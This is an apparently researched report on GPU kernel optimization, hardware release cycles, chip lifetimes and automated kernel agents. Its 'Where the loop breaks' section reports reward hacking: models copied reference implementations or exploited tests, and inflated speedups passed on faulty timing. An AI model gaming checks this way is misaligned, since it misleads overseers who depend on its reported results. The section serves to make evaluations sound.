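Kernels account for only part of the other gains. Patel and colleagues think the GB200's 20% gain probably came from maturing kernels for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through a few of them. AI Beat lists four techniques behind the MLPerf result. The first is a change in serving software that runs prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs, so that each group can use settings that suit it. AI Beat also says that the B200 hardware was the same in both rounds. The conclusion depends heavily on this claim, so it is worth checking against the official entries.

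Vendors claim larger gains. NVIDIA reports that software cut the cost of serving gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens in two months. Converge Digest repeats a claim of up to fivefold gains on the GB200 in four months. Such figures usually describe the per-user speed at which the improvement was greatest, and they use the software available at launch as the baseline.

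According to Digital Citizen, Nvidia raised the GB200's token output per megawatt fourfold in a few months on one DeepSeek-R1 workload. To find the improvements, it simulated more than 250,000 configurations and spent about 1.4 million GPU-hours on testing, the equivalent of running 160 GPUs for a year. It counts 38 major improvements and says that over 90% of them apply to other models.

A comparison with Rubin shows how much a year of such work adds. The cloud company CoreWeave tested an early Rubin rack in July 2026 and compared it with a GB200 on 2025 software. At 150 tokens per second per user, Rubin produced about ten times as many tokens per megawatt. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compares the same Rubin results with a GB300 on current software, and there the lead is only about twofold at up to 100 tokens per second per user and about fourfold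 at 200. Most of the tenfold lead therefore came from the baseline's older software, and some came from its older chip. CoreWeave's figures are unverified and come from an engineering sample, and Rubin's own software was still at an early stage of optimization.

### New models restart the clock

A kernel can become obsolete even if the chip stays the same. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, used a new method to compress and select the tokens used in attention, and stored most of its weights (the learned numbers) in four bits. Existing kernels didn't cover the new operations on either old or new chips.

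Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that DeepSeekV4 at first produced one or two tokens per second per user on the MI355X, which AMD had launched ten months earlier. That is well below reading speed. Many of the model's operations had no kernel for AMD's chips and ran as slow general-purpose PyTorch code. The four-bit weights didn't work, so the testers had to use a converted eight-bit version.

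Nvidia's chips could run V4 Pro on the first day with the open serving programs vLLM and SGLang, but not with Nvidia's own program, TensorRT-LLM. One of TensorRT-LLM's kernels assumed that each token's internal representation had 4,096 numbers, as in the smaller V4 Flash, but V4 Pro uses 7,168. A check in the code detected the mismatch and stopped the program with an error. Nvidia's engineers removed the check, and the program then ran but produced corrupted output. It took more than a week for anyone to trace the fault, and SemiAnalysis wrote the fix.

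| Chip | Period in 2026 | Gain on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X | 2 to 21 May | 11 to 14 times at equal speed per user | New kernels in place of general-purpose code |
| GB300 | April to June | 5 times at equal speed per user | Guessing several tokens ahead, layout of work across GPUs, a four-bit kernel |
| B300 | Less than a week | 3 times | One kernel for all experts, different division among GPUs |
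| B200 | Late April to 5 June | 1.7 times at equal speed per user | Kernels, four-bit weights, scheduling |

The MI355X figure in the table is much smaller than the one in the headlines. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports a 110-fold rise in 26 days, from 20.4 to 2,256 tokens per second per GPU. But the starting value is for a small batch. A larger batch already reached 67.4 on the same day, though each user's output was far too slow to be usable. The weights also changed from 8-bit to 4-bit during those 26 days. With the format and the speed per user held fixed, new kernels and the settings that went with them account for an 11- to 14-fold increase over 19 days.

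Kernels may have mattered less on the GB300. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports a rise from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second per GPU, but only the later run used multi-token prediction, in which the model guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together. Shan and colleagues attribute the main improvement since early May to a new layout, which spread the experts over 16 GPUs instead of 8 and assigned more GPUs to prefill, and they say it involved no change to kernels or precision. But in the sentence before that, they credit the most dramatic gains to a new four-bit kernel for the experts, so it is unclear how much the layout and the kernel each contributed.

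Model designs now change at least as fast as chips. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, and by July 2026 Ibarra and colleagues described it as no longer widely used. Software loses more from such a change the more closely it is tailored to one model. An August 2026 piece in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, which turns a model's whole decode phase into one permanently running kernel. On eight B200s, it gave a single user 340 tokens per second, 1.9 times the previous best. The developers had to fix tile shapes, memory placement and the role of each GPU in advance for each model, and a different attention mechanism invalidates many of these choices. TileRT supported only a few models, and a newer version of the one in the benchmark was already out.

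Number formats also change between generations. Hopper's tensor cores handle eight-bit numbers, and Blackwell's added four-bit ones. Rubin can also store weights as three-bit entries in a lookup table, which takes 3.125 bits per weight including the table. Each format needs its own kernels. A new format can also put older chips at a disadvantage. Blackwell could run V4 Pro's four-bit weights directly, while the H200 had to run a converted version that takes up more memory.

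### How often new chips arrive

Nvidia says it releases new chips every year, and its rivals now do so about as often. Google made its sixth-generation TPU generally available in December 2024 and its seventh, Ironwood, in November 2025. Amazon launched Trainium2 in December 2024 and Trainium3 a year later. AMD launched the MI300X in December 2023, the MI325X in October 2024 and the MI355X in June 2025.

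Nvidia's annual releases do not always bring a new architecture. Nvidia announced Hopper in March 2022 and Blackwell in March 2024, and the two began shipping in volume more than two years apart. The chip in between, the H200, was a memory upgrade. The B300, announced in March 2025, was a revision of Blackwell. Rubin was still at the engineering-sample stage in July 2026, a year and a half after Blackwell's first large shipments.

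The gap between incompatible designs matters more to people who write kernels. Ibarra and colleagues call Rubin, which can reuse Blackwell's kernels, a small step from Blackwell. They expect the next architecture, Feynman, to require about as much rewriting as the move from Hopper to Blackwell did. Nvidia's roadmap puts Feynman in 2028. If that expectation and the schedule both hold, engineers face a full rewrite about every three years and a round of retuning in most of the years between.

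The lag is long compared with these intervals. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, says that features important for performance arrive every year or two, and that without help from AI many developers may not finish optimizing for one generation before the next is available. The H100 fits this pattern. Its training utilization was still climbing steeply in 2024 and leveled off at about the time Blackwell arrived, so Nvidia's software took roughly the full interval between generations to catch up with the chip. Customers whose software was updated more slowly would have taken longer.

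The lag may be shorter for a compatible chip such as Rubin, but there is no full software history yet to show how much time the compatibility saves.

### How long chips stay in use

Chips stay in use for several years after newer ones are released. According to Patel and Nishball, in August 2025, more than two years after mass deployment, H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs were still the only accelerators on which anyone had completed frontier training runs. This suggests that chips can stay in the most demanding use for at least two years, after which they can move to inference, smaller models or experiments.

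Companies publish the number of years over which they depreciate servers, or spread the purchase cost in their accounts, but not how long they keep accelerators running. Microsoft and Alphabet lengthened their depreciation periods from four years to six in 2022 and 2023. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened its period from five years to five and a half, while Amazon shortened its period for some equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development.

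The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that the real useful life of a chip is two or three years. He estimated that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. On Patel and Nishball's figures, a server with eight H100s costs a large cloud company about $250,000, including its share of networking and storage. Depreciating it over three years instead of six raises the annual expense from about $42,000 to about $83,000 and lowers reported profit by the same amount.

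Burry's case depends on how quickly new chips undercut old ones. Patel and colleagues found that a GB200 rack was up to 55 times as productive per GPU as an H100 when serving a large model at 75 tokens per second per user. But an H100 server connects only eight GPUs with fast internal links, so it does especially badly on a very large model at that speed. The ratio is a poor guide to smaller models or slower service, where an owner who has already paid for the H100 keeps running it as long as its output is worth more than the electricity, space and upkeep.

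Limited power may shorten that period. Many operators can get more chips but not more power, and at ordinary speeds a Rubin chip could produce about twice as many tokens as a GB300 from the same power. These operators give up output by keeping the old chip, even if it still earns more than it costs to run. Better software has the opposite effect. The fourfold gain on the GB200 raised the value of racks that customers already owned, and Digital Citizen expects continued optimization to extend their useful life.

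Whether a chip's useful life is three years or six matters less for the world's total computing power than for company accounts, because the stock has grown so fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2025 that the total computing power of installed Nvidia AI chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and that Hopper chips supplied 77% of it. A later Epoch estimate, which also covers other makers, was about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At those rates, chips less than a year old make up 57 to 70% of all computing power, and those more than four years old make up 1 to 4%, even if none has been retired.

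A typical unit of computing power is therefore on a chip in its first or second year, when software improves fastest in the training and inference series. The stock is older when measured by number of chips, and an operator with a mixed fleet still has to maintain kernels for several generations. In February 2026, InferenceX covered six Nvidia data-center GPUs from four different years.

### Porting costs and the choice of chip

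A chip without good kernels is a poor purchase, however high its peak speed. According to SemiAnalysis, the MI355X has on paper 1.12 times the arithmetic speed of the B200, 1.6 times the memory capacity and equal memory bandwidth. The B200 leads only in the links between GPUs, which are 1.56 times as fast. Yet after the 26 days of rapid work on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the B200 still produced about five times as many tokens as the MI355X at ordinary speeds per user. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to missing kernels, incomplete fusion and untuned scheduling. The faster links must explain some of it, but a 1.56-fold advantage in one resource can't explain a fivefold difference.

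Much of AMD's new code also sat in a side branch of SGLang. Users of the main version could expect performance an order of magnitude lower until someone merged the changes. The official vLLM release in February 2026, eight months after the MI355X launched, was not optimized for the chip and failed with hard errors. Patel and colleagues add that AMD's optimizations often worked well alone but poorly together. Besides paying for the chip, buyers have to wait and spend engineers' time on these problems.

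These cases make it plausible that easier porting would help new chips win users. AMD's 19-day gain shows how much performance a focused group of engineers can recover from one chip, and if that work took less effort, AMD could do the same for more models. Ibarra and colleagues likewise see Rubin's compatibility with Blackwell kernels as a clear advantage in time to market. However, the benchmarks do not measure purchases, and buyers also weigh price, supply, reliability and the software their staff already know.

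A new chip also has to be fast enough to justify its higher cost. Patel and Nishball estimate that a GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much per GPU to own and run as an H100, so it has to be more than 1.6 times as fast to be better value. Its 2.2-fold lead in MLPerf is enough, but a customer whose software gets half of the chip's potential speed would not gain enough to justify the cost. Faster porting makes it worthwhile to replace old chips sooner, which would speed up turnover.

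With TileRT, by contrast, better code for existing chips took the place of a hardware purchase. Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company Z.ai wanted to sell very fast responses, a market that firms such as Cerebras and Groq serve with specialized chips. According to SemiAnalysis, Xiaomi and Z.ai bought no new specialized hardware. They assigned some of their existing GPUs to TileRT and kept the rest on ordinary software. They can return the TileRT GPUs to other work when demand changes.

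Easier optimization therefore helps both the newcomer and the incumbent, and which gains more depends on how much each chip's software can still improve. A new chip with immature software has more to gain than an H200 whose performance has been flat for months. But most new model designs arrive first on Nvidia's GPUs, with working kernels on the day of release, and a rival has to catch up each time. If automation made catching up almost no work, the rival would gain the most, and the choice between chips would depend more on their price and hardware than on who had already written the kernels.

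## How re-tuning is automated

Automatic methods differ in how much of a kernel they can change. An autotuner adjusts the numerical settings of a kernel an engineer has written. A learned compiler also arranges the kernel's loops, and a kernel agent can rewrite the whole program.

### Autotuners

An autotuner times many versions of a kernel on the target chip and keeps the fastest. An engineer writes the kernel with some choices left open, such as the tile size, and lists the allowed values for each. The autotuner picks a combination of values, compiles the kernel with them, runs it several times and records how long it takes. It repeats this until it has tried every combination or reached a time limit.

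For a matrix multiplication, an engineer might allow four tile heights, four widths, three slice depths, six options for how many steps to fetch ahead and two thread counts, which makes 576 combinations. Jaber and Jaber report that Triton kernels compile in one to five seconds, so compiling all 576 takes between 10 and 48 minutes. The autotuner can skip combinations that need more shared memory than the chip has. The fastest combination is specific to one matrix size and one chip, so other sizes and new chips need their own searches, which take machine time but very little of an engineer's time.

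Automatic tuning is older than AI accelerators. In 1998, Clint Whaley and Jack Dongarra presented ATLAS (Automatically Tuned Linear Algebra Software), which tuned matrix multiplication for the computer a user installed it on. They complained that hand-tuned libraries were expensive and tedious to produce for each processor design, that machines with a small market often got none, and that even a slightly different version of a machine could require a lot of new work. ATLAS ran small tests to find details such as the size of the fastest cache, then generated C code with many block sizes and loop arrangements, timed the versions and kept the fastest.

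An autotuner can replace settings that no longer suit a chip, but it can't find a schedule outside its search space. If an engineer wrote a kernel around Hopper's matrix instructions, no tile size will make the kernel use Blackwell's tensor memory.

The list of configurations to try can also be too narrow on a familiar chip. Jaber and Jaber timed PyTorch's autotuning mode, which tries several configurations of Triton kernels, on an H100. It took 330 microseconds for a softmax over an 8,192-by-8,192 table. A differently written Triton kernel took 96 microseconds, close to the chip's 80-microsecond minimum for moving the data. Fixed overhead may explain some of the gap, since the autotuning mode was also about 75 microseconds slower than cuBLAS on two smaller matrix multiplications.

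### Compilers that predict speed

Timing every candidate program is slow, so learned compilers time a few and predict the speed of the rest. In 2018, Tianqi Chen and colleagues presented TVM, an open-source compiler for AI models. TVM takes a description of a calculation and generates many possible programs for it. A small machine-learning model, called a cost model, then estimates how fast each program would run.

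The cost model takes as input a summary of the program's loops, not the program's text. The summary records how long each loop is, how much data it touches, how often it reuses that data, and whether the compiler has unrolled it or spread it over threads. The model starts untrained, so the compiler times some random candidates and trains the model on the results. The model then scores thousands of untested candidates, and the compiler times the few dozen with the best scores and uses the new timings in the next round of training.

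TVM's first tuner still needed an engineer to write a template for each operation, with the open choices marked. Ansor, which Lianmin Zheng and colleagues presented in 2020, needs no templates. It builds loop structures from general rules, fills in the details at random and improves the results by evolutionary search, guided by a cost model. Ansor can find arrangements that no one wrote down, but only ones its rules can produce. Someone has to add a rule before Ansor can use a new kind of tensor core instruction.

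A cost model must also be retrained for a new chip, because its inputs describe the program and not the hardware. In the earlier comparison, 128 by 128 tiles were faster than 128 by 96 tiles on an H100 but slower on Rubin. Each version's loop summary is the same on both chips, so a model trained on H100 timings would pick the wrong tiles for Rubin. Only new timings can correct it, although an old model may still give the search a better start than random guessing.

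### Kernel agents

A kernel agent is a language model that works on a kernel in a loop. It can change anything in the source code, including the algorithm, the division of work among threads and the choice of instructions. One round typically goes as follows:

1. The model reads the current kernel and the results of earlier attempts, and proposes a change.
2. A compiler turns the new code into a program. If this fails, the error message goes back to the model.
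3. A test runs the kernel and compares its output with that of a slower implementation known to be correct.
4. If the outputs match, a benchmark times the kernel on the chip.
5. A profiler reports what limits the speed, such as waiting for memory or a shortage of registers.
6. The system keeps the new version if it is faster and otherwise restores the old one.

Jaber and Jaber's AutoKernel is close to this basic form. A round takes about 90 seconds, split evenly between checking, timing and the model's work, so a ten-hour run completes 300 to 400 experiments. AutoKernel keeps a change only if it raises throughput by more than 1%. It moves on to another kernel after five failures in a row or two hours of work, or once it reaches a twofold speedup or 90% of the chip's peak.

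AutoKernel first profiles the whole model so it can work on the kernels that take the most time. Making a kernel 1.5 times as fast speeds up the whole model by 25% if the kernel accounts for 60% of the running time, but by less than 2% if it accounts for 5%. The paper's main speed comparisons are for the starter kernels that come with the system, so they don't measure how much speed the agent adds.

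#### Evolutionary search

A loop that keeps only the best version can get stuck when every small change to that version makes it slower. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a population of programs instead. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a workflow in which an engineer supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator. The system samples earlier programs from a database and includes them in a prompt, and language models write modified versions. The evaluator compiles and scores these, and only the best of the correct ones enter the database.

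To keep the population varied, AlphaEvolve also considers features such as program length and complexity, so a slower program with an unusual design can survive long enough for later changes to improve it. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a fast, cheap model generates many of the ideas, and a stronger model contributes fewer but better ones.

In AlphaEvolve, fixed rules decide which earlier programs the model sees and when the evaluator runs. Nvidia's AVO leaves those decisions to a coding agent, which can look up documentation, compare old versions, run tests and debug a change before it submits anything. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran such an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for seven days on attention kernels for the B200. The agent explored more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions.

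The best kernel reached 1,668 TFLOP/s. For causal attention, it was 0.4 to 3.5% faster than Nvidia's cuDNN and 5.0 to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. For dense attention, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long sequences, and the differences on shorter ones were too small to measure reliably. Nvidia made these measurements itself, and experts had already spent months optimizing the baselines.

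One of the agent's changes reallocated registers among threads. The kernel had followed FlashAttention-4 in giving 192 registers to each softmax thread, 80 to each thread that rescales the running results and 48 to each of the rest. Profiling showed that the rescaling threads were running out of registers and using slower memory, while the softmax threads had registers to spare. The agent changed the split to 184, 88 and 56, which kept the total the same and made dense attention 2.1% faster.

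The largest single gain that Chen and colleagues analyze came from removing a shortcut. The kernel had checked whether any thread in a group needed to rescale its results, and skipped the step if none did. The check made threads wait for one another, which took more time than skipping the arithmetic saved. The agent's new version always computes the rescaling factor and uses 1 where no rescaling is needed. Removing the check also allowed a faster way of keeping memory operations in order. Together, these changes made dense attention 8.1% faster.

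Chen and colleagues also compared AVO with three systems that follow fixed rules, giving each the same amount of time on an H100. AVO's kernels were about 31% faster than those from the best of the three, but were still often slower than the hand-tuned reference kernels. In the prefill phase of the compressed attention that DeepSeek's models use, they were faster than the reference on only 10.5% of workloads.

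#### Reinforcement learning

The agents above use a general-purpose language model as it is. Reinforcement learning instead improves the model by rewarding it for good kernels. Baronio and colleagues trained a model called Kevin this way. An incorrect kernel scores zero, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speedup, which is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's.

A poor first attempt may lead to a good kernel later, so each attempt is also credited with 40% of the next attempt's score, 16% of the score after that, and so on. Suppose the first kernel is wrong, the second is correct but runs at half PyTorch's speed, and the third runs at twice PyTorch's speed. Their scores are 0, 0.8 and 2.3, so the first attempt is credited with 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 2.3, or about 0.69.

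Baronio and colleagues tested Kevin on 100 tasks in the style of KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch operations that a model must write faster kernels for. With 16 tries of eight rounds each, Kevin found a correct kernel for 82% of the tasks, compared with 56% before this training. Its best kernels averaged 1.10 times the speed of PyTorch's standard mode, up from 0.53. A single try succeeded on 46% of the tasks and averaged 0.40 times PyTorch's speed, counting failures as zero.

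Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) scaled up this approach in *CUDA Agent*. They generated 6,000 training tasks, mostly by having a language model combine PyTorch operations, and used 128 of Nvidia's H20 GPUs to check and time the results. The trained model's kernels averaged 2.11 times the speed of PyTorch's compiler on KernelBench, compared with 0.69 times for the original model and 1.46 times for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. These averages leave out incorrect kernels, and the compiler is an easier baseline than the hand-tuned attention kernels that AVO was compared with.

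Some operations are easier to speed up than others, so rewarding raw speedup favors the easy ones. Dai and colleagues instead gave fixed rewards of −1 for a wrong kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 for one more than 5% faster than PyTorch's standard mode, and 3 for one that also beat the compiler by that margin. When they rewarded raw speedup, the average speedup fell from 2.11 to 1.25.

### Where the loop breaks

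An agent's results are only as good as its tests, because the search keeps any kernel that scores well, whatever the reason. Baronio and colleagues found that models copied the reference implementation instead of writing a kernel, which produces correct output without doing the task. They added rules to reject such answers. A weaker 7-billion-parameter model on which they tried the method exploited the tests and failed to learn.

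A kernel can also pass a test even if its results are wrong. Softmax over a row of 8,192 numbers between 0 and 1 yields weights below 0.0002. If the test accepts any output within 0.01 of the correct value, a kernel that writes only zeros will pass. Other faults appear only at certain sizes or in certain runs. AutoKernel therefore tests each kernel on eight to ten input sizes in three number formats, and also on extreme values and awkward dimensions such as 1,023 and 4,097. It also runs the same input three times and requires identical output, which can reveal threads that interfere with one another.

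Timing can also go wrong because a GPU works separately from the processor that sends it instructions. A program can continue as soon as it has queued a kernel, so a timer that doesn't wait for the GPU to finish measures only the queuing. Dai and colleagues cite a kernel from Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer (2025) that was supposedly 150 times as fast as the baseline, but an outside programmer timed it again and found it three times slower.

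Dai and colleagues made their timer wait for the GPU to finish, ran each kernel a few times before measuring, and averaged repeated runs. They blocked the agent from editing the testing scripts or calling PyTorch's built-in functions. Roofline analysis can also test claims of large speedups. cuBLAS reaches 66% of an H100's peak on the 8,192-sized multiplication, so no kernel that does the same arithmetic in the same number format can be more than about 1.5 times as fast.

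Small measured gains can be due to chance. If an agent times 300 equally fast kernels with a random error of about 1%, the one with the best time will appear nearly 3% faster than average. Chen and colleagues ran each benchmark ten times, which reduces this error but does not remove the effect of gradual changes, such as a chip heating up.

A real gain can also be irrelevant if it applies only to input sizes that nobody uses. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper on Meta's kernel agent of the same name, criticizes benchmarks that use standard operations at fixed sizes. In production, the number and length of requests keep changing.

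Chen and colleagues tested their attention kernel on 80 combinations of batch size, sequence length and masking, most of which the agent had never tuned for. It was faster than FlashAttention-4 on 74 of them, but the average gain was only 3%, compared with up to 10.5% on the sizes used in the search. The average gain over cuDNN was 10%, larger than on the original sizes, and the gain was greatest on large batches of very long sequences.

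The search can stall even if its tests are sound. Chen and colleagues saw the agent fix one compilation error and then hit another, or alternate between fast kernels with wrong results and slower correct ones. AVO has a supervisor that detects such patterns and suggests new directions. Without it, the agent's kernel for one type of decode attention took 34.6 microseconds instead of 18.4 after a 24-hour search.

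### Results from production

Google, Meta and OpenAI say they use kernels in production that their agents wrote or improved. Their figures are all self-reported.

Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix multiplication kernel for training its Gemini models on TPUs. AlphaEvolve rewrote only the rule that chooses tile sizes for each matrix shape, so it could not change the mathematical operation. Google collected real shapes from the kernel's users, used half of them for the search and kept the other half to test the result. With the new rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule Google's experts had designed.

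Google DeepMind says this shortened Gemini's training by 1%. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so it must have accounted for about 5% of training time before. Google had a practical reason to evolve a rule instead of running an autotuner, because a good rule works for any shape, while an autotuner has to search again whenever a researcher changes the shape.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel for GPUs by up to 32.5%. It edited compiler-generated intermediate code for a single configuration of one transformer. The search tested the code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. Google does not name the GPU or compare the kernel with Nvidia's libraries.

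Meta uses KernelEvolve to optimize kernels for its ad-ranking models on Nvidia and AMD GPUs and on its own MTIA chips. The system stores its attempts as a tree, so it can go back to an earlier kernel and try a different change. *KernelEvolve* reports speedups over PyTorch ranging from 1.25 times for a search operation in ad retrieval to 17 times for part of a normalization step on MTIA. PyTorch is often a weak baseline for unusual operations because no one has tuned kernels for them, so these figures do not show how the system compares with an expert.

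For Meta, having a kernel at all can matter more than having a fast one. If a chip lacks a kernel for one step of preparing the data, Meta has to run that step on separate servers. In one case, the slowest 1% of requests then took at least 97 milliseconds, compared with 61 when the client prepared the data and sent it straight to the accelerator. An automatically written kernel can avoid the extra trip even if it runs far below the chip's peak performance. This is especially useful on proprietary chips, for which language models have seen little example code.

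The largest claimed cut in total costs is in OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol model autonomously rewrote the company's production kernels in Triton and Gluon, a related language that gives more control over the hardware. It says these rewrites and "broader kernel advancements" from the same model cut the cost of serving OpenAI's models by 20%. To save that much, kernels would have to run 1.25 times as fast on average if they accounted for the entire cost, and faster if they accounted for only part of it.

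OpenAI does not name the chip, describe the old kernels or say how long the work took. A 20% saving would be impressive if the old kernels were already mature, but close to the normal gains from the first months of software work if they were early versions for a new model or chip. OpenAI also developed FpSan, an open-source tool that helps check whether the kernels compute correct results.

### What a search costs

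Most of these searches take hours or days, while the expert work they are supposed to replace takes weeks or months.

| System and task | Duration of the search | Expert work for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AutoKernel, several kernels | About 10 hours overnight | Weeks for one matrix multiplication kernel |
| AVO, attention on the B200 | 7 days | Months for cuDNN or FlashAttention-4 |
| AVO, adapting that kernel to a variant of attention | 30 minutes | Not stated |
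| AlphaEvolve, tile sizes for Gemini | Days | Weeks |
| KernelEvolve, one kernel on one platform | Hours | 2 to 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's production kernels | Not stated | Not stated |

Google has elsewhere estimated that AlphaEvolve replaced several months of expert work instead of weeks. Either way, the time saved per kernel adds up across a company's chips. Meta tested KernelEvolve on 160 PyTorch operations on three platforms, or 480 combinations, and reports that all the kernels gave correct results. An expert taking two to eight weeks per kernel would need 18 to 74 years to write that many.

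Few sources give the dollar cost of a search. Baronio and colleagues cite about $15 per kernel for an earlier agent system and consider that high, although an expert's salary for one day would be far more. Chen and colleagues do not give the cost of AVO's model calls, but they report a larger search on H100s in which eight agents shared their best kernels every four hours and used up to 256 GPU-hours per task. The resulting kernels were 4 to 13% faster than the best from eight agents that worked alone on the same budget. Reinforcement learning is expensive at the start because it involves training a model as well as testing kernels, but the trained model can then write many kernels.

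The comparison with expert time makes agents look better than they are, because several of them start from the experts' work. AVO had the source code of FlashAttention-4 among its reference materials, so its seven days of work built on the months people had spent on that kernel. AlphaEvolve tuned an existing Gemini kernel. AutoKernel comes with 18 starter kernels and 909 lines of instructions, including advice for particular chips. The 30-minute adaptation is a better example of saved labor, but it started from AVO's finished kernel and was for the same chip.

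People also still have to build the tests and decide whether to use the result. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026. InfoQ (2026) quotes JetBrains, a software company that uses it, as saying that its engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release, while AlphaEvolve narrows the options they have to search.

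## How well automated optimizers handle unfamiliar hardware

Most kernel agents with strong results worked on chips for which people had already written a lot of code, and several started from an expert's kernel for the same chip. When a chip is new, experts are still writing kernels for it, and a language model whose training data predates the chip has seen almost no code for it. Automation can shorten the lag before a new chip has fast kernels only if it works under those conditions.

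*KERNELSHIFT* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents handle unfamiliar hardware on Arm processors. The agents optimized 99 kernels from four open-source libraries for successive extensions of the Arm instruction set, each of which adds new instructions. Although these processors are CPUs rather than accelerators, the newest extension, SME2, changes how programmers write matrix multiplications, much as tensor cores did on GPUs.

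### From vectors to matrix tiles

A vector instruction applies one operation to several numbers at once. With Neon, the oldest of the four extensions in KernelShift, one instruction can multiply four pairs of four-byte numbers. SVE allows longer vectors, whose length depends on the chip, and SVE2 adds more operations. A programmer moving a kernel from one of these extensions to the next has to learn some new instructions but can often keep the kernel's structure.

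SME2 adds matrix tiles, square blocks of storage inside the processor that hold running totals. One instruction multiplies every number in one vector by every number in another and adds the products to a tile. For the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 4), it adds 3 and 4 to the top row of the tile and 6 and 8 to the bottom row. To multiply two matrices, a kernel repeats this for each column of the first matrix and the matching row of the second. A vector on Apple's M4 chip holds 16 four-byte numbers, so one instruction computes 256 products, compared with four on Neon.

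A kernel that uses the tiles also has to rearrange its inputs and switch the processor into a "streaming" mode, in which some ordinary instructions don't work. Vector code therefore needs a redesign before it can benefit.

Each agent in KernelShift started from simple C++ loops. It had 40 calls per kernel, which it could use to compile a version, test and time it on the target chip, or inspect the machine code. A kernel's score is the expert version's running time divided by the agent's, averaged over input sizes the agent couldn't see. A score of 1 means expert speed, and a kernel with wrong results scores zero.

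On SVE, the best agents' code ran 2.74 times as fast as ncnn, a library for running vision models, and 1.95 times as fast as llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. The best agent's code ran only 0.70 times as fast as KleidiAI, Arm's collection of hand-tuned kernels.

Huang and colleagues measured adaptation by comparing each model's scores before and after a change of extension. They tested the step from SVE to SVE2 on eight loops whose expert versions need SVE2 instructions, and the step from SVE to SME2 on six KleidiAI kernels, mostly matrix multiplications.

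| Model | SVE2 score ÷ SVE score | SVE score, matrix kernels | SME2 score, matrix kernels | SME2 ÷ SVE | Final SME2 kernels that use matrix tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.29 | 15 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.03 | 5 of 18 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 5 of 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 1 of 18 |
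| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not tested | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.41 | Not reported |

All four models tested on SVE2 kept 94 to 105% of their speed relative to expert kernels. On SME2, three of five models lost more than half of theirs. Their code did not necessarily run slower in absolute terms, because the expert kernels use the matrix tiles and an agent that keeps writing vector code falls behind them.

The two Claude models avoided a drop in score for different reasons. Opus 4.8 used the tiles in most of its final kernels, but its rise from 0.44 to 0.56 is uncertain because the second score had a standard deviation of 0.20 over three runs. Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about a quarter of expert speed, and 13 of its 18 final kernels didn't use the tiles at all. GLM-5.3 had the highest SVE score of the five models and lost more than half of it, so a high score with familiar instructions did not predict a high score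 with the new ones.

The contrast between the two steps may also reflect the choice of kernels. The SVE2 test used fairly simple loops, for which the agents' code was already 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the expert code. The SME2 test compared the agents' code with the best-tuned code in the benchmark.

In the best documented success at adapting to SME2, Opus 4.8 was working on a matrix multiplication with two-byte inputs. The C++ loops it started from ran at 0.004 times expert speed. Its first tile kernel didn't compile because it collected scattered data from memory, which is impossible in streaming mode. The next two versions ran but gave wrong results, because the masks that tell the instruction which numbers to use counted the four-byte outputs instead of the two-byte inputs.

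By the ninth call, the agent had a correct kernel that ran at 0.37 times expert speed. Spreading the work over all four tiles the chip provides for four-byte totals raised that to 0.80. Rearranging the inputs was then the slowest part, and the agent sped it up with Neon instructions. By call 29, the kernel ran at 0.94 times expert speed, more than 200 times as fast as the original loops. Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote vector code for the same task and reached 0.06 and 0.05 times expert speed, respectively.

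### New instructions that made kernels slower

Comparing SVE with SME2 also means comparing two machines, an Amazon Graviton3 and an Apple M4. Huang and colleagues removed that difference by running GPT-5.6 Luna only on the M4 and varying the instructions it could use. They tested 20 KleidiAI kernels, with three runs each.

| Instructions available on the M4 | Average score | Final kernels (of 60) | Compilations that failed, first run |
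|---|---|---|---|
| Neon only | 0.141 | 59 Neon, 1 plain C++ | 13% |
| Neon and streaming vectors | 0.059 | 1 Neon, 25 streaming, 34 plain C++ | 20% |
| All of SME2, including matrix tiles | 0.085 | 23 Neon, 17 streaming, 20 plain C++, none with tiles | 24% |

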